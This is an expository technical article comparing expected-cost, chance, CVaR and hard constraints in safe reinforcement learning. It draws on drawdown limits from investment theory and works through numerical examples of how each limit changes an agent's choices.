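# Maximum-loss constraints for safe reinforcement learning agents

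## What it means to limit an agent's loss

A maximum-loss constraint is a rule that forbids a decision-maker from losing more than a fixed amount, however events turn out. Investment theorists have studied one such rule, the drawdown limit, since a 1993 paper by Grossman and Zhou. A portfolio under this limit must never fall more than a set percentage below its highest value so far. The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A program that steers a vehicle or trades shares can do damage while it earns reward, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning study how to limit that damage. Most of their methods limit the average damage, which can stay low even when a rare attempt ends very badly.

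### The agent, its runs and its costs

The agent is the program that learns and acts. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may also involve chance. A run, which many papers call an episode or a trajectory, is one complete sequence of states and actions. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different runs.

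Each step yields a reward, which measures success at the task, and a cost, which measures harm and is zero or more unless stated otherwise. The sum of the costs over a run is its total cost, C. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a mathematical model made up of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward, the cost, and a budget d, the largest total cost that the constraint allows. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

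For example, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studies simulated robots in locomotion tasks where the cost is 1 at every step on which the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a run stays within budget if the robot speeds on at most 25 steps. Many papers also discount costs, multiplying later ones by a shrinking factor. The definitions below still apply if C is replaced by the discounted total.

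### Four limits on the total cost

Because C varies from run to run, "keep C within d" can mean several things. Most methods take it to mean that the average of C over runs must not exceed d. This is an expected-cost constraint, the standard form since Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that this constraint does not guarantee that every run stays within d. The paper's safety theorem holds "with high probability" over the randomness of the learning process, but it still limits only the average cost. The expected-cost penalty is a similar approach that has no budget and instead subtracts λ times the expected cost from the expected reward, where λ is fixed.

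A chance constraint requires that the probability of a run's C exceeding the budget d be at most δ. With δ = 0.05, up to one run in twenty may exceed the budget, by any amount.

The size of the excess does matter under a limit on conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs, and the constraint requires this average to be at most d. With α = 0.1 and a sample of 100 runs, one sorts the runs by cost and averages the ten most expensive. (Some authors label the same quantity by 1 − α, so that their 0.90 is 0.1 here.) An equivalent formula, which Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, take as their definition, is

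CVaR = minimum over w of [ w + (1/α) × the mean of max(C − w, 0) ],

where the minimum falls at the cost that marks the start of the worst fraction α.

Calculating CVaR needs care when many runs have the same loss. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, works through a loss that is 0 with probability 0.80, 10 with probability 0.15 and 50 with probability 0.05. The worst tenth of this distribution consists of the 5% with loss 50 and another 5% with loss 10, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = 30. Averaging every outcome with a loss of 10 or more would give 20, because those outcomes make up a fifth of the distribution, not a tenth. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the properties of CVaR for discrete distributions like this one, which are common in models based on scenarios or finite samples.

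A hard bound requires C to stay within d with probability one. It is also called an almost-sure constraint, because mathematicians call an event of probability one "almost sure". Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, formulate it as a limit on the units of damage in any single run. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, motivate it with aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of a safe landing may not be enough. Whether a policy satisfies a hard bound depends only on the support, which is the set of outcomes possible under the model. If d is below 1,000 and a cost of 1,000 can occur, the policy violates the bound whether the probability of that cost is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

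### How the four limits compare

For any policy and any α,

mean of C ≤ CVaR ≤ largest possible C.

The first inequality holds because the mean of C is α times its average over the worst fraction α of runs plus (1 − α) times its average over the rest. C is no higher in the remaining runs than in the worst ones, so the overall mean cannot exceed the average over the worst. The second inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. A policy that satisfies a hard bound therefore satisfies the CVaR constraint with the same budget, and a policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint satisfies the expected-cost constraint, but the converses do not hold.

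Chow and colleagues note that CVaR equals the mean cost at α = 1, grows as α shrinks, and tends to the largest possible cost as α goes to 0. For any number m below that maximum, some fraction of runs costs more than m. Once α is smaller than that fraction, every run in the tail costs more than m, so their average, the CVaR, does too. Since m can be as close to the maximum as we like, CVaR must approach the maximum. For example, if a policy costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, its CVaR is 10 at α = 0.1, 100 at α = 0.01, and 1,000, the maximum, at α = 0.001. At α = 0.001, an estimate from sampled runs would depend on only one run in a thousand.

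The chance constraint does not fit into this ordering because it limits a probability rather than an amount of cost. A hard bound implies it for every δ. A CVaR constraint implies it for δ = α, because if a fraction α or more of the runs exceeded d, the worst fraction α would all exceed d, and so would their average. The implication can fail for smaller δ. A policy that costs 30 with probability 0.08 and otherwise nothing has a CVaR of 24 at α = 0.1, which is within a budget of 25, but it exceeds that budget in 8% of runs and so violates a 5% chance constraint. A chance constraint also does not control the mean. A policy that costs 1,000,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing satisfies a 5% chance constraint, but its mean cost is 10,000.

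An expected-cost constraint can enforce a chance constraint if the cost counts unsafe steps. The probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number at or below δ keeps the probability at or below δ too. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to relate seven formulations to one another. The expected-cost constraint can be far stricter than necessary. If a robot enters a hazard in 1% of runs and then spends 100 steps there, the expected number of unsafe steps is 1, which is 100 times the probability of an unsafe run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that a suitable cost function makes the expected-cost limit imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

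### The final total, every moment and the running peak

A hard bound d can apply to the total cost at the end of a run or to the running total at every moment. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) calls the first an almost-sure constraint and the second an anytime constraint. Sootla and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent when costs are never negative, because the running total cannot fall after it passes d.

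When costs can be negative, limiting the final total is not the same as limiting the running total at every step. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car, where the cost is fuel burned, the budget is the tank's capacity and refuelling is a negative cost. If the tank holds 40 litres and the trip has two stretches that each use 30, a driver who adds 30 litres between the stretches has running totals of 30, 0 and 30. If the only filling station is at the end of the second stretch, the totals are 30, 60 and 30. Both plans finish at 30, within the budget, but under the second the car runs out of fuel during the second stretch, when the total reaches 40.

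Some constraints apply to single steps instead. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the largest single cost in a run, reasoning that one severe violation can be catastrophic even if the total cost is small. A run with a hundred steps that cost 1 each has a peak cost of 1 and a total of 100, while a run whose only cost is one step of 20 has a peak and a total of 20, so neither kind of limit can replace the other. An expected-cost budget gives even less protection at a single step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet such a budget and still produce isolated unsafe actions.

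A drawdown limit caps loss relative to a moving reference point. Drawdown is the fall of a running value, such as an investor's wealth, from its highest level so far, as a fraction of that level. The limit, written D, is the largest drawdown allowed at any time. *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model* (Cherny and Obłój, 2011) describes the general form, in which wealth must stay above a given function of its maximum to date. *On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) requires the limit to hold on every path of returns in the support, which makes it a hard bound.

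With D = 0.2 and a starting wealth of 100, the floor is 80. If wealth climbs to 200, the floor rises to 160. At 170 the investor has a cushion of 10, the amount by which the current value exceeds the floor. At 150 the investor is still 50 ahead and has used none of a loss budget measured from the starting value, but the drawdown is 0.25, which exceeds the limit. The permitted loss in money grows with the peak, from 20 at the start to 40 when the peak is 200. (Hsieh distinguishes absolute drawdown, which measures the fall in money, from percentage drawdown.) Since the peak is never lower than the starting value, the 20% limit always preserves at least 80% of the initial wealth.

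### Five options under one budget

A small example shows how much the choice of limit matters. An agent must choose once from five options, with a budget of d = 25. The reward is certain, and only the cost is random.

| Option | Reward | Cost | Mean cost | Probability that cost exceeds 25 | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | always 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
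| C | 8 | 1,000 with probability 0.001, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| D | 10 | 1,000 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| E | 12 | 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |

The mean is the cost of the bad outcome multiplied by its probability: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 for option C, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for option D and 100 × 0.1 = 10 for option E. In all three, the bad outcome has a probability of at most 0.1, so the worst tenth of the distribution contains all of the cost. The CVaR is therefore the mean divided by 0.1, which gives 10, 100 and 100. Options A and B each have a fixed cost, so the mean, CVaR and largest cost are equal for each option.

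All five options satisfy the expected-cost constraint, since no mean cost exceeds 25, and the agent takes option E for a reward of 12. A 5% chance constraint rules out option E, which goes over budget 10% of the time, so the agent takes option D for a reward of 10. The CVaR constraint rules out options D and E, which each have a CVaR of 100, leaving option C as the best choice, with a reward of 8. The hard bound also rules out option C, because a cost of 1,000 can occur, so the agent takes option B for a reward of 4.

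Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward than constraints on averages, and the drop in reward from 12 to 4 fits that pattern. But a tighter constraint doesn't always lower the largest possible cost. Replacing the expected-cost constraint with the chance constraint moves the agent from option E to option D and raises its largest possible cost from 100 to 1,000, where it stays under the CVaR constraint. An overseer who cares most about the worst case would therefore do better with the expected-cost constraint, the loosest of the four, than with the chance or CVaR constraint.

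Lowering the budget for the mean does not help, because no such budget makes the agent choose option B. A budget that admits option B, with its mean of 20, also admits options C, D and E, all of which give more reward. A budget below 1 excludes all four and leaves only option A, with a reward of 1. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that policies optimal under mean or chance limits can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrary amount, and that shrinking the budget until they comply can sacrifice an arbitrary amount of reward.

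These results also depend on the agent having to pick a single option. If it could randomize, it could meet the chance constraint by taking option E with probability 4/9 and option D otherwise, which would exceed the budget exactly 5% of the time and raise the average reward from 10 to about 10.9. Under the CVaR constraint, it could take option C with probability 5/6 and option E otherwise, for a CVaR of exactly 25 and an average reward of about 8.7. Randomizing gains nothing under the hard bound, because every option in the mixture must respect the budget by itself, and the best of them has at least as high an average reward as the mixture. McMahan and Zhu show that the same holds over many steps for anytime constraints, whereas mean and chance limits typically require randomized policies.

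Option E has the same costs as an example that Tetteh and Fleming use, and their measurements show a similar gap in trained agents. They tested five standard algorithms that limit mean cost on Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, and ran each trained policy 100 times. On one navigation task, constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19 across three trained policies, which was within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. Its mean cost was low partly because it did little of the task, with a return of only 2.9. Three of the other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their mean costs were roughly twice the budget.

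## How drawdown limits work in investment theory

Fund managers have practical reasons to avoid large drawdowns. Cherny and Obłój note that many fund clients have a stop-loss provision, so a large fall from the peak can lead to a sudden withdrawal of money from the fund. Goldberg and Mahmoud explain in *Drawdown* (2016) that people who invest with borrowed money may have to sell at the bottom and miss the recovery if they cannot get funding after a sharp fall in the market. Anyone can avoid drawdowns by holding only cash, so the problem is how much an investor can earn while keeping every possible drawdown within the limit.

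### Holding risky assets in proportion to the cushion

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, solved this problem for an investor who divides wealth between cash and a risky asset. The investor has constant relative risk aversion, which means that a gamble over 10% of wealth is equally attractive to a rich and a poor investor. The best policy is to hold the risky asset in proportion to the cushion:

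amount in the risky asset = m × [wealth − (1 − D) × peak],

where the multiple m depends on the asset and on the investor's risk aversion.

With D = 0.2 and m = 2, when wealth is at a peak of 100, the floor is 80 and the cushion is 20, so the investor holds 40 in the asset. If the asset falls by 10%, wealth drops to 96 and the cushion to 16. The holding should now be 32, so the investor sells 4 of the remaining 36. Each further loss removes a fraction of the remaining cushion, and the holding shrinks towards zero as wealth approaches the floor. If prices move without jumps and the investor trades continuously, wealth never reaches the floor.

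The policy resembles constant-proportion portfolio insurance, an older strategy whose floor does not depend on how wealth has moved. Grossman and Zhou's floor rises with the peak, so at a peak of 100, a gain of 1 raises the floor by 0.8 and adds only 0.2 to the cushion, while a loss of 1 reduces the cushion by 1. The investor should therefore expect the risky holding to fall when wealth is at a peak. Close to the floor, gains and losses of the same size change the cushion equally, so the holding tends to rise because the asset gains on average. Grossman and Zhou conjecture that if many investors behaved like this, their reluctance to take more risk at an all-time high would create "resistance" levels in the market.

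### Converting an unlimited portfolio into a limited one

Grossman and Zhou worked with a single asset whose price follows a lognormal model, in which returns have a constant mean and volatility. Cvitanić and Karatzas extended the solution to several assets. They also linked the problem to one without a drawdown limit, as Agarwal and Sircar (2018) recount in *Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio*. Cherny and Obłój then showed that this link holds for a very wide range of markets, utility functions and floors. (A utility function assigns a value to each level of wealth, and the investor maximizes its average.)

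Their tool is the Azéma–Yor transformation, which converts the wealth of an investor without a limit into the wealth of an investor with one. Let both start with 1. Let Y be the wealth of the unlimited investor and P the peak of Y so far. For a drawdown limit D, the limited investor's wealth is

W = P^D × [1 − D × (1 − Y/P)].

The term 1 − Y/P is the drawdown of Y. When Y is at its peak, this term is zero and W equals P^D, which is also the peak of W. The drawdown of W is therefore always D times the drawdown of Y. Y stays above zero, so its drawdown stays below 100% and the drawdown of W stays below D.

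Suppose D = 0.2 and the unlimited portfolio grows from 1 to 32, then loses half its value. The limited portfolio grows from 1 to 32^0.2 = 2, then loses 10%, which leaves 1.8. If the unlimited portfolio had lost 99% instead, the limited one would have lost 19.8%.

The investor can produce this wealth by trading. The cushion, which is W minus the floor of (1 − D) × P^D, equals D × P^(D−1) × Y. While P is constant, the cushion rises and falls by the same percentages as Y. So the investor puts an amount equal to the cushion into the unlimited portfolio and the rest into cash, which is Grossman and Zhou's rule again. The proof requires that wealth never jump to a new peak, because the investor has to adjust the holding as the floor rises.

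The transformation also shows which unlimited portfolio to use. Cherny and Obłój prove that an investor with utility function U and limit D can do exactly as well in the long run as an unlimited investor whose utility from wealth Y is U(Y^D). The limited investor does at least as well because W is never less than Y^D. To show that the limited investor does no better, they loosen the limit slightly, show that the corresponding unlimited investors do at least as well as the limited one, and then shrink the loosening to zero.

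For an investor with constant relative risk aversion ρ, the change of utility means replacing ρ with 1 − D + Dρ. With D = 0.2 and ρ = 6, the new value is 2. The limited investor therefore manages the cushion as an unlimited investor with a risk aversion of 2 would manage all her wealth. The two investors have the same long-run value, but Cherny and Obłój point out that the unlimited investor's drawdowns may be arbitrarily large.

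The method works for other floors too, such as one that moves up only when wealth passes certain thresholds. The general transformation is F(P) − F′(P) × (P − Y), where F is an increasing function that depends only on the floor, so the investor can work out the transformation before choosing a model of prices.

### The cost in long-run growth

Logarithmic utility gives the simplest result. An investor with this utility and no limit achieves the highest possible long-run growth rate, and gamblers call the corresponding stake the Kelly bet. Since the logarithm of Y^D is D times the logarithm of Y, the limit multiplies the growth rate by D and leaves the best unlimited portfolio unchanged. With zero interest, an investor with a 20% limit keeps one fifth of the maximum growth rate. If cash earns interest at a rate r and the floor also rises at that rate, Cherny and Obłój's formula gives a growth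 rate of D × g + (1 − D) × r, where g is the maximum. A 20% limit then reduces the growth in excess of interest by 80%.

If an asset beats cash by 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 20% and zero interest, the Kelly bet in the lognormal model is 0.08/0.2² = 2 times wealth, and wealth grows at 8% a year. Under a 20% drawdown limit, the investor holds twice the cushion in the asset, which is 40% of wealth at the peak, and the growth rate falls to 1.6% a year.

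An investor can achieve the same growth with a small fixed bet. Betting a fraction f of the Kelly amount yields 2f − f² of the maximum growth rate. This share is 0.2 when f = 1 − √0.8, or about 10.6%. The investor then always keeps about 21% of wealth in the asset, roughly half of what the limited investor holds at the peak. The limited investor holds less than 21% once the drawdown exceeds 10.6%.

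The fixed bet eventually breaches any drawdown limit below 100%, because every year there is some chance of a fall that large. In this example, the standard formula for Brownian motion with drift gives an average wait of about 174 years for a 20% drawdown, so the guarantee is worth little over a working lifetime to an investor who trusts the lognormal model and its numbers. It is worth more if the asset may do badly for much longer than the model predicts, because the holder of the fixed bet would keep losing money while the limited investor would lose at most 20%.

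A drawdown limit reduces growth mostly because its floor rises with the peak. *Optimal portfolios of a long-term investor with floor or drawdown constraints* (Cherny and Obłój, 2013) shows that a fixed floor does not reduce the long-run growth rate. An investor with 100 and a fixed floor of 80 can put 80 in cash and 20 in the growth-optimal portfolio. If that portfolio grows a thousandfold, the investor has 20,080, about a fifth of the 100,000 that an investor with no limit would have. The investor with the fixed floor always has at least a fifth as much as the unlimited investor, so the floor's effect on the annual growth rate fades with time. An investor with a 20% drawdown limit would have only 398, and the unlimited investor would have 251 times as much. After millionfold growth, the unlimited investor would have about 63,000 times as much.

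The long-run growth rate is a crude measure, though. Cherny and Obłój note that it does not distinguish between two investors whose wealth is the same from some date onwards. It can also be the same for two investors when one has a fifth as much money as the other, a difference that matters to anyone who plans to spend the money.

### Trading at intervals

Investors trade at intervals, and prices can jump between trades. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (Klass and Nowicki, 2005) showed that the strategy is no longer optimal for long-run growth in discrete time. Cherny and Obłój's proof does not apply in discrete time either, because every new peak is now reached by a jump.

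The size of the steps matters because a gain adds less to the cushion at the peak than below it. With a 20% limit and a peak of 100, a gain of 10 from a wealth of 90 raises the cushion from 10 to 20. The same gain from 100 raises it only from 20 to 22, because the floor rises to 88. When one step can carry wealth past the old peak, the best multiple of the cushion can depend on how far wealth is below the peak. Hernández-Bustos and Hernández-Hernández (2022), in *Portfolio management under drawdown constraint in discrete-time financial markets*, characterize the best long-run growth rate for this case using dynamic programming, which finds the best decision now from the value of the positions it could lead to.

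### Which actions are safe

Hsieh considers a fixed number of trading periods and first asks which holdings, given current wealth and its peak, keep the drawdown within D after the next period, whatever return occurs. The investor knows the set of possible returns and pays trading costs in proportion to the amounts held.

The answer takes three steps.

1. The new floor is 1 − D times the new peak, and the new peak is either the old peak or the new wealth, whichever is larger.
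2. If the new wealth is above the old peak, it is itself the new peak, so the drawdown is zero and the limit holds. If it is not, the peak and the floor stay where they were. In both cases the limit holds exactly when the new wealth is at least as high as the old floor.
3. The new wealth is the current wealth minus the loss. It stays at or above the old floor for every possible return exactly when the largest possible loss is no greater than current wealth minus the floor, which is the cushion.

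So an action is safe if and only if its largest loss under any return in the assumed support, including costs, is no larger than the cushion. An investor who follows this rule in every period never exceeds the limit, and any action that breaks it would push the drawdown past D under at least one supported return. The rule does not use probabilities or assume that returns are independent over time, but a return outside the assumed support can still cause a breach.

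For example, an investor with a cushion of 10 may hold up to 100 of an asset that can lose at most 10% in a period. An investor who sells the asset short loses when it rises, so if it can gain at most 5%, the largest safe short position is 200.

With several assets, the result depends on which returns can occur together. Suppose an investor must not lose more than 10. Shares and bonds can each lose 10%, but whenever one falls the other holds its value. The investor can then safely hold 100 in each, because the largest possible loss is 10. An investor who knew only each asset's range of returns would have to allow for both falling at once, and could hold only 50 in each.

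Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading*, proved an earlier version without trading costs, mainly for a single stock. They tried it on Tesla shares with a 5% drawdown limit, choosing the multiple of the cushion from 60 daily returns at the start of 2014. Over the following 60 trades, an account of 10,000 grew to about 10,050 with a drawdown of about 5%. A Kelly investor who could not borrow ended with about 11,360, but had a drawdown of 22.5% along the way. Three months of one stock is weak evidence of typical returns, but it illustrates how much a tight limit can reduce returns when a volatile asset recovers from its falls.

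### Choosing among the safe actions

The worst loss of a portfolio grows in proportion to its size. Hsieh uses this fact to write every safe action as

holding = cushion × γ,

where γ is any portfolio whose worst supported loss is at most 1. If a single asset can lose at most 10%, γ can be as high as 10, so the investor may hold up to ten times the cushion. This factorization requires that every portfolio other than pure cash be able to lose money under some supported return. Because it covers every safe action, an investor who searches only among cushion-based policies misses nothing.

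The factorization also simplifies the search for the best policy. Hsieh's investor maximizes expected final wealth, and returns are now independent from one period to the next. In principle the best action depends on both wealth and the peak. But doubling both of them doubles every safe holding and every later outcome, so only their ratio z matters, and it always lies between 1 − D and 1. If the investor chooses γ and the return is x, wealth as a fraction of the old peak becomes

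v = z + [z − (1 − D)] × (γx − trading costs).

The peak grows by a factor of max(1, v), and the new ratio is v / max(1, v). Let J_k(z) be the best expected final wealth from period k onwards, per unit of the current peak. At the end, after N periods, J_N(z) = z. Working backwards,

J_k(z) = maximum over γ of the mean of [ max(1, v) × J_(k+1)( v / max(1, v) ) ].

This is a Bellman recursion, the standard equation of dynamic programming, in one variable. An investor can solve it numerically by calculating J on a grid of ratios, working backward from the last period.

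The number of remaining periods affects how much the investor holds. Suppose an asset gains 10% with probability 0.6 and loses 10% with probability 0.4, trading is free, D = 0.2, and the investor starts with 100. With two periods to go, the recursion gives γ = 10, so the investor borrows 100 and holds 200 of the asset. A loss takes wealth to the floor of 80, where it stays. A gain takes wealth to 120 and the cushion to 24, and the investor then holds 240 and finishes with 144 or 96. The expected final wealth is 106.88.

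With four periods to go, the best choice at the peak drops to γ = 7.5. The investor holds 150, and a loss leaves a cushion of 5. Expected final wealth is about 110.6, compared with 110.4 if the investor bet the whole cushion at once. The smaller bet does better because any cushion left after a loss now has three periods to grow. If the investor bets all of it each period, it grows by 20% a period on average, or 73% over the three periods, as long as wealth stays below the peak. The best multiple also depends on the distance to the peak. At a wealth of 85, with the same peak of 100 and four periods left, it is still 10.

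The choice of objective matters as much as the horizon. Agarwal and Sircar study an investor who cares only about the ratio of final wealth to its peak. This ratio cannot exceed 1, so the investor has little to gain near the peak. With constant volatility, the best strategy is to sell the risky asset as wealth approaches the peak and build up a position when wealth is close to the floor. Grossman and Zhou's investor instead holds the largest share of wealth in the asset at the peak. Both investors face the same kind of drawdown limit, which restricts the actions they may take but does not determine how much risk they should choose.

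### Fixed fractions and the cushion rule

A simpler way to respect a drawdown limit is to hold the same fraction of wealth in the asset throughout. Hsieh shows that over N periods a fixed fraction is safe exactly when its worst loss in a single period is at most

1 − (1 − D)^(1/N).

The investor never reduces the fraction after a loss, so it has to be small enough that N worst returns in a row would not breach the drawdown limit D. With D = 20%, a worst daily return of −10% and 252 trading days, the largest allowed loss per day is 1 − 0.8^(1/252), or 0.0885% of wealth, so the investor may hold only 0.885% of wealth in the asset. Under the cushion rule, the investor starts with a cushion of 20% of wealth and may hold ten times that, or twice the investor's wealth.

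The larger holding is safe only because the investor will reduce it after a loss. The table shows how an investor with 100 fares under four policies.

| Policy | Holding at the start | Wealth after one worst day | Wealth after five worst days in a row | Holding after five worst days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction of 0.885% | 0.885 | 99.91 | 99.56 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 times the cushion | 50 | 95 | 84.75 | 11.87 |
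| 5 times the cushion | 100 | 90 | 80.63 | 3.13 |
| 10 times the cushion | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If an investor holds ten times the cushion in the risky asset, a single worst-case daily fall of 10% uses up the whole cushion and ends all risk-taking. At five times, each such fall halves the cushion, so some always remains, but after five of them the investor holds very little of the asset. Six days of 10% gains would then bring the asset back to its original price, but the investor would need nine to return to 100 because they sold on the way down.

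Hsieh proves that the best cushion-based policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any safe fixed fraction, and strictly higher if there are at least two periods and the fixed fraction has a positive expected return after costs. This is because an investor could copy the fixed fraction until the last period and then risk the entire cushion on the same mix of assets. There is no later period to save the cushion for, and the fixed fraction would usually leave some of it unused. The extra bet has a positive expected return, so this investor does better on average than one who keeps to the fixed fraction, and the best policy does at least as well as this investor.

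This result concerns the average, and the distribution behind it can be much riskier. In the two-period example above, the largest safe fixed fraction is about 106% of wealth, which gives an expected final wealth of 104.27, against 106.88 for the cushion-based policy. But the cushion-based policy ends at 80 with probability 0.4, compared with 0.16 for the fixed fraction. It also finishes exactly at the floor 64% of the time. An investor who dislikes this can replace expected wealth with a risk-averse objective and still use the same set of safe actions.

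Hsieh also compared the policies on data for two exchange-traded funds, SPY (US shares) and TLT (long-dated US Treasury bonds). The 2,910 pairs of daily returns from January 2015 to July 2026 were both the support and the distribution for the simulations. At every positive limit tested, from 5% to 60%, the cushion-based policy had the higher estimated expected return over 21, 63 and 252 trading days. Over the two shorter horizons, the best γ was roughly constant, so a fixed multiple of the cushion was enough to capture the gain. The simulations drew each day's returns independently from the same historical set, so no simulated loss could be worse than the assumed worst case, and bad days clustered only by chance.

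### Lock-in at the floor

When the cushion is zero, the only safe action is the null action of holding only cash. Wealth then stays at the floor and the cushion stays at zero, so the investor can never again take a risk without possibly breaking the limit. This lock-in applies however good the remaining opportunities are, because any holding that could lose money could take wealth below the floor.

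In Hsieh and Barmish's Tesla test, the investment dropped to zero once the drawdown reached the limit, which they compared to a stop-loss order. In Agarwal and Sircar's model, the investor also stops trading in the risky asset on reaching the floor and accepts the utility at that level.

Interest on cash can free the investor from the lock-in if the floor stays fixed. With a floor of 80 and cash earning 4% a year, wealth of 80 grows to 83.2 after a year, giving the investor a cushion of 3.2. Agarwal and Sircar let the peak grow at the interest rate, so their floor rises as fast as the cash and the lock-in is permanent.

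An investor who always bets less than the full allowed multiple never reaches the floor as long as returns stay within the assumed range. But the holding can become so small that the result is almost the same as reaching the floor. An investor who starts with 100 and keeps five times the cushion in the asset would hold only about 0.10 in it after ten worst days in a row.

### Limiting the average of bad drawdowns

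Investors can avoid permanent lock-in by limiting an average of the worst drawdowns instead of the largest possible one. Two such measures apply CVaR to drawdowns, but they differ in what they average.

Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin proposed conditional drawdown at risk in *Portfolio optimization with drawdown constraints* (2004). It is the average of the worst fraction α of the drawdowns recorded at every moment of a portfolio's history. It equals the average drawdown at α = 1 and approaches the maximum drawdown as α approaches 0. The measure takes account of how long drawdowns last. Suppose that over 100 days, one portfolio has a drawdown of 10% on a single day, another has a drawdown of 10% on fifty days, and neither has a drawdown on its remaining days. Their maximum drawdowns are equal, but at α = 0.1 the conditional drawdown at risk is 1% for the first and 10% for the second.

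Goldberg and Mahmoud introduced conditional expected drawdown, which uses only the maximum drawdown of each run and averages it over the worst fraction α of runs. It is therefore the CVaR of the maximum drawdown. Goldberg and Mahmoud measure drawdown as the fall in cumulative return, without dividing by the peak. They prove that the measure is convex, meaning that the conditional expected drawdown of a mixture of two portfolios is never higher than the weighted average of their conditional expected drawdowns. Convexity makes the measure easier to use in optimization because any local minimum is also the overall minimum.

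Drawdown depends on the order of gains and losses, even when the final result is the same. Five gains of 1 and five losses of 1 always add up to zero, but the maximum drawdown is 1 if they alternate and 5 if the losses come together. Goldberg and Mahmoud fitted models to US share and bond returns in which each return depends partly on the one before. The strength of this dependence was much more correlated with conditional expected drawdown than with volatility or expected shortfall (another name for CVaR). They also warn that the frequency of the data matters, because daily values don't show a crash that reverses within the day.

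Individual runs can still go well past a limit on either average. If 5% of runs have a maximum drawdown of 30%, another 5% have a maximum drawdown of 10%, and the rest have less, the conditional expected drawdown at α = 0.1 is 20%. The portfolio would satisfy a 20% limit on this average even though 5% of runs lose 30% from their peak.

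## Expected-cost constraints and penalties

Constrained Markov decision processes were first developed for purposes other than safety. Altman's 1999 book considers a controller with several objectives, and its publisher, Routledge, gives delays, losses and throughput as examples. The operator of a data network can sensibly limit the average delay. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning later adopted the same model and used the cost to represent harm.

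### Why averages are easy to work with

The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, even when the terms depend on one another. An agent's expected total cost is therefore

expected cost = sum over all states s and actions a of x(s, a) × c(s, a),

where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and x(s, a) is the expected number of times per run that the agent does so. The expected reward has the same form. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that explains Altman's main results, derives them from these expected counts, which specialists call the occupancy measure.

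For each state, the expected number of visits equals the probability that the run starts there plus the expected number of transitions into it. These equations are linear in x, and so are the expected reward and the limit on expected cost. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In state s, the resulting policy takes each action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total expected visits to s.

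Such a policy depends only on the current state, and the agent would gain nothing by remembering what the run has cost so far. For any policy with a memory, the same division produces a policy without one that has the same counts, and so the same expected reward and cost. (If runs have a fixed length, the state must include the step number.)

However, an expected-cost constraint treats policies with the same mean cost as equally good, even when their risks differ. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and speeding costs 1 per step. One policy speeds on each step with probability 2.5%, independently of the other steps. Another decides at random at the start of each run whether to speed on every step or not at all, and speeds in one run out of 40. Both have a mean cost of 25, but the first rarely costs more than 40, while the second costs 1,000 in the runs where it speeds.

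### Randomizing to use up the budget

The best policy under a limit on mean cost often mixes safe and harmful behavior. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route, with a reward of 1 and no cost, or a shortcut, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 100. With a budget of 25, the best policy takes the shortcut in one run out of four. Its mean cost is 25 and its mean reward is 2, twice what the safe route earns, but each run through the shortcut has a cost four times the budget.

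*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, an agent with K cost limits never needs to randomize in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted costs. Some engineers would rather avoid randomizing entirely, because it is hard to explain to a customer or a court why a machine chose at random. But ruling it out makes the problem much harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that even checking whether any policy can satisfy the limits without randomizing is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

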